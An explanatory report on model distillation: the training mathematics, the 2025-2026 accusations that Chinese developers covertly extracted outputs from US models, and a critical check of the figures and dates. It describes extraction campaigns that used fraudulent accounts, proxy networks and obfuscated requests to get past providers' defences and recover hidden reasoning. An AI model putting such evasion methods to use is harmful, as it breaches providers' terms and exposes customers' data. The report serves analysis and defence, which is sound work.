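# Speeding up AI development by training on rivals' models

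## What it means to train on a rival's model

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. For more than a decade, developers have used it mostly on their own systems, to turn a large model into a smaller and cheaper one. It became a political issue when US companies reported that Chinese competitors were covertly using American models as teachers on a large scale. The dispute is about whether training on a competitor's outputs lets a developer catch up faster, and whether doing so is wrong.

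The accusers, mainly US companies and agencies, say that training on a rival's model saves most of the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes competitors acquiring capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost", and CyberScoop reported that three US security agencies called the practice a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. Sceptics accept that it helps but doubt that it is decisive. The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* stops short of calling it a crucial factor in what Chinese developers achieve. Defenders regard it as ordinary practice. Chinese officials described it that way to the US Commerce Department in July 2026, according to a Reuters review in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Much of the evidence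 comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which sell the models in question and have a commercial interest in the outcome of the dispute.

### The stages of training, and where a rival's outputs enter

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts these numbers, usually in three stages.

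In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks. The developer then does supervised fine-tuning (SFT), collecting requests paired with good replies and training the model to reproduce the replies token by token. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks itself, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The scorer may be a program that checks a number or runs code, or it may be another model, called a reward model.

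A rival's outputs matter mainly after pretraining, partly because the later stages need far less text. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, are trained on several trillion words, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset of Olmo 3, an openly published model, was about 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects. A developer can plausibly collect that much through an API, the paid interface through which software sends requests to a company's model.

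The most direct method is to use the rival model's replies as example answers. The developer sends the model many requests, stores each request with its reply, and fine-tunes the student on the collection. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes this as the common procedure, in which the developer queries the teacher on problems in some domain and then runs SFT on the replies. If the teacher also outputs its reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, the developer can store that too.

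RL needs other things, above all a large supply of varied tasks. A rival's model can write those, and Anthropic reported requests that seemed designed to produce tens of thousands of them. A rival's model can also grade answers. In one campaign that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the prompts gave Claude, Anthropic's model, a marking scheme and had it score answers, making it a reward model. In that arrangement, the student may learn from the teacher's scores without ever training on its text.

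Developers also use rivals' models to clean data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu used Claude to score and filter training data, tidy up reasoning transcripts, write tasks and supply solutions, among other jobs. Interconnects considers most distillation to be of this fairly benign kind, in which a developer processes many tokens of existing material to produce a few good ones. The mix seems to be shifting. In a February 2026 letter to a US House committee, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI described Chinese developers moving beyond copied reasoning to pipelines that combine synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and a form of preference training.

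In reinforcement learning (RL), the student model has to learn from its own attempts, because the aim is to make its better attempts more likely. Another model's attempts cannot replace them, and generating them uses most of the compute in RL, as Interconnects points out. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) likewise concludes that a developer that distils will probably still have to build the training environments and run the RL itself.

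### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The technical sense of "distillation" goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), by three Google researchers working on image and speech recognition. The paper starts from the observation that a trained classifier gives a probability to every wrong answer as well as to its top answer, and that the sizes of those probabilities are informative. For example, a picture of a BMW has a very small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. A student model trained only on the label "BMW" doesn't get this information.

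A network gives each possible answer $i$ a score $z_i$ and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so that the tiny probabilities of wrong answers grow large enough to influence training. The student computes its own probabilities $p_i$ at the same temperature, and training then minimises the cross-entropy between the two:

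$$L_{\text{match}} = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

This quantity is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. When the correct answers were known, Hinton and colleagues got better results by adding a lower-weighted second term for them. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" shows how much a small network can learn from a larger one. In a test on handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors and the smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, softened with a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training material. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after a correction for its tendency to guess 3 too rarely. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the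 large network's probabilities for other digits, which reflect how much a given 2 or 8 resembles a 3.

### Training on the teacher's text

A language model makes a choice of this kind at every position in a text, so the loss becomes a double sum. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out two versions for machine translation. In the word-level version the student matches the teacher's whole distribution at each position $j$, with $k$ running over the entire vocabulary, $x$ standing for the request and $y_{<j}$ for the text so far:

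$$L_{\text{match}} = -\sum_j \sum_k q(y_j = k \mid x, y_{<j}) \, \log p(y_j = k \mid x, y_{<j})$$

In the other version the teacher writes out a complete text $\hat{y}$, and the student trains on it as it would on any text:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_j \log p(\hat{y}_j \mid x, \hat{y}_{<j})$$

The loss is now the ordinary next-token loss of SFT, computed on text the teacher wrote, and it no longer includes the teacher's probabilities $q$. This is how developers distil from a rival today.

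Training on the teacher's text can work well. On English-to-German translation, Kim and Rush got better students this way than by matching the teacher's probabilities word by word, and on Thai-to-English the two methods did about equally well. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality. They also noted how training on text relates to matching the full distribution. If the teacher's texts are random samples from its distribution, then $L_{\text{text}}$, averaged over many samples, equals the loss for matching the teacher's distribution over whole texts. But each sampled text shows only one token per position, while the full distribution gives the probability of every alternative, so Hinton and colleagues expected a student with access to the probabilities to need much less data.

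An API normally sends back only finished text, which limits a competitor to the text method. Full matching would require a probability for every entry in the vocabulary at every position, and Interconnects states that API models do not expose the right information. The formula also compares the two models entry by entry, so in its plain form both must cut text into the same tokens, which models from different companies often do not. A company that distils its own model need not face either problem. Access is also not a problem with an open-weight model, because anyone may download its parameters, run it and read off the probabilities.

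Some specialists therefore object to the word "distillation." Epoch AI calls it an inaccurate name for training on a model's outputs, and according to Interconnects, "synthetic data" describes the practice better. But the looser sense has prevailed in company reports and in Congress.

### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

In an invented example, a teacher model is asked how many boxes of 12 eggs a bakery must buy if it needs 150 eggs. The model writes that 12 boxes hold 144 eggs, which is six too few, so the bakery must buy one more box. Then it gives the answer, 13.

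If the developer keeps only the answer, and "13" is a single token, $L_{\text{text}}$ has one term, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to "13" right after the question. Training raises that probability. The student learns that 13 goes with this question, but it learns very little that would help with a similar one, such as how many boxes of 18 eggs a bakery must buy to get 200 eggs.

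If the developer keeps the reasoning as well, the sum has a few dozen terms, one for each token of the working. These terms push the student to fill as many whole boxes as possible, subtract, find the shortfall and add a box. The same steps solve the second bakery's problem, although the answer is different. Eleven boxes hold 198 eggs, which is two short, so the bakery needs twelve.

Training on the teacher's probabilities would also distinguish between kinds of error. Suppose that at the final position the teacher gives 0.90 to "13", 0.08 to "12" (the answer without rounding up) and 0.02 to everything else combined. Two students each give 0.50 to "13", but one gives 0.40 to "12" and 0.10 to the rest, while the other gives 0.10 to "12" and 0.40 to the rest. With training on the text alone, both have a loss of 0.69 at that position. With matching (at a temperature of 1, and counting "everything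 else" as one entry), the first student's loss is 0.74 and the second's is 0.83, because the first student's probabilities are closer to the teacher's.

Bare answers still have an important use in RL. A developer can have the student try the egg problem many times and reward the attempts that end in 13. The student eventually learns good reasoning, but the developer has to spend compute on all the failed attempts.

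A trace is valuable mainly because it spares the student much of this search. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, explains that RL taught the model to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and drop approaches that aren't working in its "chain of thought", OpenAI's name for the trace. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. The traces show the habits behind such a gain, so a competitor that collects enough traces can train on those habits directly with SFT, the cheaper method. Anthropic argues that the benefit also extends beyond the subjects of the stolen exchanges, because general reasoning ability affects performance on nearly every task. But Interconnects reports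 that researchers have seen many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from the start and showed users a model-written summary instead. One reason was that it wanted the option of monitoring the raw reasoning for signs of problems such as manipulation. That required not training the reasoning to follow company policy or users' preferences, and OpenAI did not want to show users such unfiltered text. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI did not want other models training on reasoning work it had paid for. He objected to the decision as someone who builds on such models. OpenAI conceded that hiding the traces had disadvantages.

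Other companies followed. Google at first let users read the reasoning of its Gemini models, then quickly withdrew it. Interconnects thought this was probably for fear of distillation. By February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing showing summaries of reasoning as the usual practice and Gemini's reasoning as a common target. Anthropic has been the most explicit about the motive, writing in September 2026 that Claude now summarises its reasoning and that this makes stolen transcripts less useful for training another model.

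### Whose model, and on what terms

The mathematics of distillation is the same whoever owns the teacher model, and most distillation is uncontroversial. Companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner told the Senate. A student model can even outperform its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet outperformed the larger Opus line for a time, and Interconnects attributes much of that period to good internal distillation from Opus.

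Owners sometimes permit distillation, and Google's cloud business sells it as a service. Academic researchers often train on the outputs of commercial models, and Toner reports that people in the field largely accept this as long as the result does not compete commercially with the teacher model. This tolerance is informal and may go further than the written terms allow.

Unauthorised distillation is distillation from a competitor's model against its terms of service. All three large US developers have concluded that the Chinese campaigns they detected were unauthorised distillation. Toner considers this a breach of contract, though how much legal force such terms have is a separate question. The companies also define their labels differently. Anthropic reserves "illicit distillation" for covert extraction on an industrial scale, typically using fraudulent accounts. Google Threat Intelligence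 Group uses "distillation attack" much more widely, including for attempts by researchers and private companies all over the world. Figures for "attacks" from different companies are therefore not comparable.

Distilling a model is different from stealing its parameters, though people often conflate the two. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think-tank, says in Mint's *American labs say China's AI tigers are copycats* that China is "in effect, stealing the weights" of America's best models, which is wrong as a description of what happens. The weights of a leading model fill a file of probably several terabytes, and to copy it a thief has to break into the company's systems or have help from inside. Whoever holds the file has the whole model, as Toner explains, without needing the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went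 into it, and can modify it at will. A distiller doesn't get the file, and needs a pretrained model of its own and the computing power to train it further. Even then, according to the Reuters review in The Straits Times, distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities.

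## The accusation: extraction as a core method of Chinese developers

The accusation began in January 2025 as a suspicion about one Chinese model. By September 2026, three US agencies were accusing six Chinese companies of making extraction the core of their development strategy. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each published findings between those dates, and most of the figures come from Anthropic.

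### From DeepSeek R1 to Congress

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. The model, which anyone could download, did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. Just over a week later, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. Bloomberg reported that security researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had noticed people they believed were linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024. Neither company published its evidence. OpenAI also began raising its concerns in private soon after R1 appeared, according to a Bloomberg article in the *Taipei Times* (2026).

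On 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House select committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and described "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences. According to a summary of the memo by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think-tank, *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), OpenAI said that DeepSeek had kept extracting from ChatGPT throughout the year after R1, while reportedly preparing its next major model. This was a more serious charge than the one in 2025, because OpenAI was now describing a continuing supply of training material rather than a one-off shortcut.

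Google published its findings on Gemini the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group described one campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts on a wide range of tasks. The operators apparently wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. It did not accuse any Chinese developer of extraction.

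Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute nevertheless cited Google's report as evidence against China. He told the House committee in April 2026 that all the major US developers, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of such attacks (Mahmood, 2026).

Anthropic was the first to publish names and numbers together. On 23 February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the developer of the Kimi models) and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also made the strongest claim about what such extraction achieves, writing that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models and that observers who credit Chinese innovation are misreading it.

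The White House adopted the accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in a memo that the campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Anthropic then accused Alibaba, the e-commerce company that develops the Qwen models, in a letter to two senators dated 10 June. Reuters saw the letter, and *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported its figures. Anthropic called the campaign the largest known attack of its kind on the company. According to *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), it also told the senators that such campaigns turn hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a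 subsidy for the country's rivals. In September, Anthropic published a longer account covering seven Chinese developers, with far higher figures.

### Anthropic's figures

| Disclosed | Company | Period counted | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 | about 24,000 for all three February campaigns |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | not stated | over 3.4 million | hundreds |
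| February 2026 | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million | no separate figure |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | not stated |
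| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February total. Alibaba accounts for four-fifths of the September total. DeepSeek's increase is the steepest. In July it averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than five times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Some of the growth may be due to Anthropic strengthening its detection software during the year.

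The two figures for Alibaba overlap, so they cannot be added together. The June figure covers 45 days, at an average of 640,000 exchanges a day. The September figure starts from May, so it covers most of the same period. Even if the September count includes every exchange in the June count, it contains at least 122 million others. If those all came after 5 June, Alibaba must have averaged about 2.2 million a day for eight weeks. This is possible, since Anthropic puts the campaign's peak at nearly 3 million a day, but the operators would have had to stay fairly close to that peak throughout. Anthropic may also have traced more of the May traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter. Its September report does not explain the difference. The numbers of accounts are also hard to reconcile, because the letter gives almost 25,000, while the report gives nearly 5,000 for one pool and no size for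 the other.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much useful training data a company obtained. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days to Zhipu, but says Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already extracted. Moonshot and DeepSeek also used Claude to answer their own customers, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot kept "at least a portion" of those exchanges.

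In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who also writes the Interconnects newsletter, puts the size of a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) dataset at around a million prompts with high-quality replies. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek are small by that rough standard, enough for an experiment or a first round of training. Alibaba's 151 million are far more than one such dataset needs, even if Alibaba discarded most of them.

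### What the companies wanted

All three campaigns in the February disclosure focused on coding, using software tools, and carrying out long tasks with little supervision, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive abilities. Moonshot also targeted data analysis, computer vision and agents that can operate a computer, while DeepSeek targeted reasoning on a wide range of tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks this was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

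Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. The traffic consisted of repetitive requests aimed at a few skills, so the sudden switch suggests that someone was managing it centrally and wanted to train on the best model available. The switch alone would be weak evidence, because ordinary customers also move to new models quickly.

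By the summer, Claude's reasoning had become the main target. Alibaba's campaign collected reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, mostly on software engineering and long tasks, and turned them into SFT data for Qwen. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu of collecting traces as well. It concedes that some attempts to recover Claude's hidden reasoning succeeded. Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved the targeted skills with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it gives no figures for the gains.

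Some of the help that Anthropic describes was engineering work rather than distillation. Alibaba's staff used Claude to develop training environments for reinforcement learning (RL), build internal infrastructure and work on new model architectures. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company better known for facial recognition, used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. Such help can speed up a developer's progress even if none of Claude's replies enter the training data, and American developers use AI models in the same way every day.

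### Customers' requests sent on to Claude

In September Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot customers who thought they were using Kimi received Claude's answers. In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests, through accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. It then extracted Claude's reasoning from saved exchanges and used it for training.

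DeepSeek was more selective, according to Anthropic. It checked incoming requests for signs that a customer was using another company's coding tool, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and forwarded requests from some of these customers to Claude Opus. Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars as well as the MiMo models, answered its customers with MiMo and afterwards ran the saved conversations through Claude. It had offered a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro and then extended it. Most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending, so Anthropic suspected that Xiaomi had arranged the trial partly to collect conversations.

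This would make commercial sense. Lambert writes that getting good prompts is now often the hardest part of building an SFT dataset. A developer that forwards its customers' work to Claude gets both realistic tasks and strong answers, and its customers pay for part of the process.

The practice also exposed customers' data to a company they had not chosen. The forwarded material included names, email addresses, login details and corporate documents. In one case, an employee of a Chinese technology company used what seemed to be DeepSeek to analyse internal papers, and the full specifications of their employer's main AI programme ended up on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers. It thinks the practice is probably inconsistent with privacy law and the developers' own terms.

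If the charge is true, it also casts some doubt on outside tests of these models. People who evaluated Kimi or DeepSeek through the developer's own service may sometimes have been testing Claude. Tests on downloaded weights don't have this problem.

### The joint advisory

The broadest accusation came in a September 2026 advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the name Zhipu uses abroad) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies judge that the Chinese government probably knew about this.

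The agencies write that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They say it significantly shortens development and reduces the cost of training a frontier model. It also lets Chinese developers keep closing the gap without comparable spending on computing power, electricity and basic research, according to the summary in Asianet Newsable's *US agencies warn of China's 'industrial-scale' AI data extraction*. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, urged US companies to protect themselves at once.

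The agencies list the American models each company used and the skills it sought. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* calls this level of detail unusual. StepFun, for example, used Claude and GPT-5 models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding of its Step 4 model. By mid-2026, Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop step-by-step reasoning. Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's disclosures, which omit StepFun but include Xiaomi and SenseTime.

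The agencies' case for calling extraction a "core" method is weaker than its detail suggests. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much a company wanted the material and how hard it worked to get it, but not how much of the finished model came from it. To establish that, the agencies would need to know how the companies trained their models, or compare models trained with and without the extracted data. Their executive summary also gives no figure for the time saved.

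The agencies also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of acquiring data through distillation. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the general-purpose model on which it built R1. DeepSeek said in the report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. So it was never the full cost of developing V3, even without distillation, nor was it the cost of R1.

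### How the accusers identified the companies

Anthropic says it traced with high confidence each campaign in its February disclosure to a specific company. It compared the requests' IP addresses, metadata and servers, and in some cases other companies had seen the same operators on their own systems. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, and Anthropic traced them to particular researchers at the company. For Moonshot, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, the timing of the campaign fitted the company's published product plans.

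The links to named employees are the most persuasive of these. A shared internet address may belong to a reseller with hundreds of customers, but a match with several people at one developer is hard to dismiss and proves that the developer's staff used Claude. Anthropic relies on the content of the traffic to show that they were collecting training data. Close variations of one request arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of accounts.

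Attributing a particular exchange to a particular company is harder. Chinese developers reach Claude through proxy networks, in which resellers pool accounts and hide who is using the model. Anthropic says one network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Some accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests for DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore has to work out which requests in the shared traffic belong to which company, and it has not explained how. It has probably identified the companies more reliably than it has counted their exchanges.

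Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic has published no logs, account lists, web domains or internet addresses from the distillation campaigns, although the same September report gave other investigators web domains and an internet address to look up for a network of fake dating apps. The agencies' findings on each company do not distinguish what the agencies discovered themselves from what American developers told them. If they relied heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, their advisory is less of an independent confirmation than it seems.

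The charge against Kimi K3 drew criticism because the US government did not make its evidence public. Moonshot released a preview of K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Six days later, Kratsios announced that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best publicly available model, to develop K3. Alberto Romero, in *White House's Response to China Lacks Confidence in America*, objected that Kratsios had presented no evidence, and noted that free open-weight models threaten Anthropic's revenue. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers interviewed by the South China Morning Post also objected to the lack of evidence.

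There was some indirect public evidence. Users posted a screenshot in which K3 introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed the model's answers statistically and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them, according to The Insider's Russian-language article *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. Lambert explains that this can happen because a student model trained token by token on another model's text also picks up phrases that recur in it, including the teacher's name.

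Such tests can't show which Claude model was the teacher, or whether Moonshot got the text directly from Claude or from the internet, where people post many conversations with Claude. Moonshot was also not due to publish K3's weights until 27 July, so these early users had to use a hosted service. If Moonshot was forwarding some requests to Claude that month, as Anthropic alleges, a few of the answers may have come from Claude itself. Repeating the test on the downloaded weights would rule out that possibility.

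### Whether the dates fit

Outsiders can check part of the accusation against release dates. The agencies write that "between late 2024 and mid-2025" DeepSeek distilled twelve American models to train R1 and V3. Most of those models did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1 and V3.

| Period | American models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek | DeepSeek's R1 and V3 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2025 | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024) | V3 (December 2024), R1 (20 January 2025) |
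| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7 (February), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews (April), Claude Sonnet 4 (22 May) | V3 update (March), R1 update (28 May) |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4 (July), Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 (August), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September) | V3.1 (August), V3.2-Exp (29 September) |
| December 2025 | none | V3.2 |

The table omits two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", because OpenAI never sold models under exactly those names. The agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or the mini and nano versions of GPT-4.1, from April 2025.

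The list makes sense only if "R1 and V3" includes later versions, which the agencies do not say. DeepSeek kept the V3 name for a series of updates, and V3.2, released in December 2025, could have been trained on the output of every model on the list. But then the stated period is wrong, because Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after mid-2025. Either the agencies gave the wrong dates for the extraction, or they misidentified which model was trained on the output of some of the listed models.

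This matters most for the original R1, which started the dispute. Of the models on the list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time, and neither is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for a reasoning model in late 2024, is not on the list. DeepSeek may still have used answers from GPT-4o or o1, and the timing of Microsoft's reported observation fits. But the agencies' list offers little support for the idea that R1's reasoning came from an American reasoning model.

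The advisory has smaller problems of the same kind elsewhere. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so they must mean a later version of M2. Their list for Moonshot counts one Google image model twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and under its nickname, "Nano Banana". It also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose outputs Moonshot could train on without covert access. These slips don't disprove the campaigns, but they suggest that the agencies compiled the lists loosely and that an entry is not proof that a particular teacher contributed to a particular student.

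Anthropic's disclosure has a similar problem. Anthropic says Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. But Alibaba released the first Qwen 3.5 models in February 2026, less than two weeks after Opus 4.6 came out. The exchanges that Anthropic counted from May onwards cannot have gone into those models, though they may have gone into later ones.

The timeline is tightest for Kimi K3, which Moonshot trained, according to the agencies, with "significant" data it extracted from Fable 5. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US Commerce Department restricted it, and Freifeld reports that Anthropic responded by disabling access worldwide. According to Uren, Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the restrictions. Customers regained access from the beginning of July, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. ASCII.jp's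 *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reported doubts that 15 days were enough for large-scale distillation. That count excludes the days in June when Fable 5 was available, which bring the total to about 18.

Eighteen days is long enough to collect a useful dataset. Moonshot's 23 million exchanges between May and July come to about 250,000 a day. At that rate, it could have gathered some 4.5 million in 18 days if it had sent everything to Fable, several times the size of Lambert's typical SFT dataset. Using the data in time would have been harder. Moonshot must have finished most of K3's pretraining before Fable was available. Lambert also describes SFT as only the start of a long process in which the developer generates and filters more data and then refines the model with extensive RL. He concludes that Fable probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models.

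The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees. In *On Kimi K3*, he writes that K3 clearly learned from Claude and that much of this likely came from Fable, but that distillation is nowhere near the whole explanation for the model's quality.

Anthropic's report fits Lambert's view better. In September, two months after Kratsios's announcement, Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases had involved Fable. The only company Anthropic describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up and switched to other models. Anthropic says the vast majority of Moonshot's forwarded requests went to Opus. Moonshot may still have made some use of Fable, and the government may know things Anthropic does not. On the public evidence, Moonshot very probably trained K3 partly on Claude's outputs, but those outputs came mainly from older Claude models, and any contribution from Fable was late and small.

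### What the accused companies have said

The companies have said little in public about the specific charges. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the 28.8 million exchanges. Neither Moonshot nor Anthropic, which makes Fable, had commented on the charge about that model when ASCII.jp reported it. The Chinese government has dismissed the American complaints as groundless, but its response does not address any company's accounts or training data.

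DeepSeek has given the most specific answer. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. Mahmood told the House committee that DeepSeek's paper described using external data to improve R1. This does not contradict what the researchers told the referees, because external data need not come from a competitor's model.

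Their denial covers only one model and one American company, and it came before Anthropic published anything about DeepSeek. It does not address the 12.1 million exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted in July 2026, or the claim that DeepSeek sent its customers' requests to a competitor without telling the customers.

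## The sceptics' view: a useful start that does not carry a model to the frontier

Nathan Lambert made the sceptics' case in three articles between February and August 2026, drawing on his work on the openly published Olmo models. Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, wrote in June 2026 that people have oversold the effect. Kevin Xu visited most of the leading Chinese developers before setting out a similar view in his newsletter Interconnected (not to be confused with Lambert's Interconnects). Lambert and Millidge both build models that learn partly from other models' outputs, so they know the method first-hand and have a reason to defend it.

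In his April 2026 White House memo, Kratsios conceded that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

### Why reinforcement learning needs the model's own attempts

Lambert and Millidge think a rival's text is most useful in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and SFT in which the model continues to predict text, but from a smaller, better-chosen collection. There the text introduces habits such as checking a result. In February, Interconnects estimated that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is at least seven times the size of Olmo 3's SFT dataset, and Lambert accepted that this much text could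 meaningfully improve a model. But he expects much of a leading model's final performance to come from reinforcement learning (RL), where a rival's text is of little direct use.

The algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), illustrates why. The model writes a group of attempts at one question, and a program scores them. An attempt with score $r_i$ then gets an "advantage", which measures how far it stands above or below the rest of its group:

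$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

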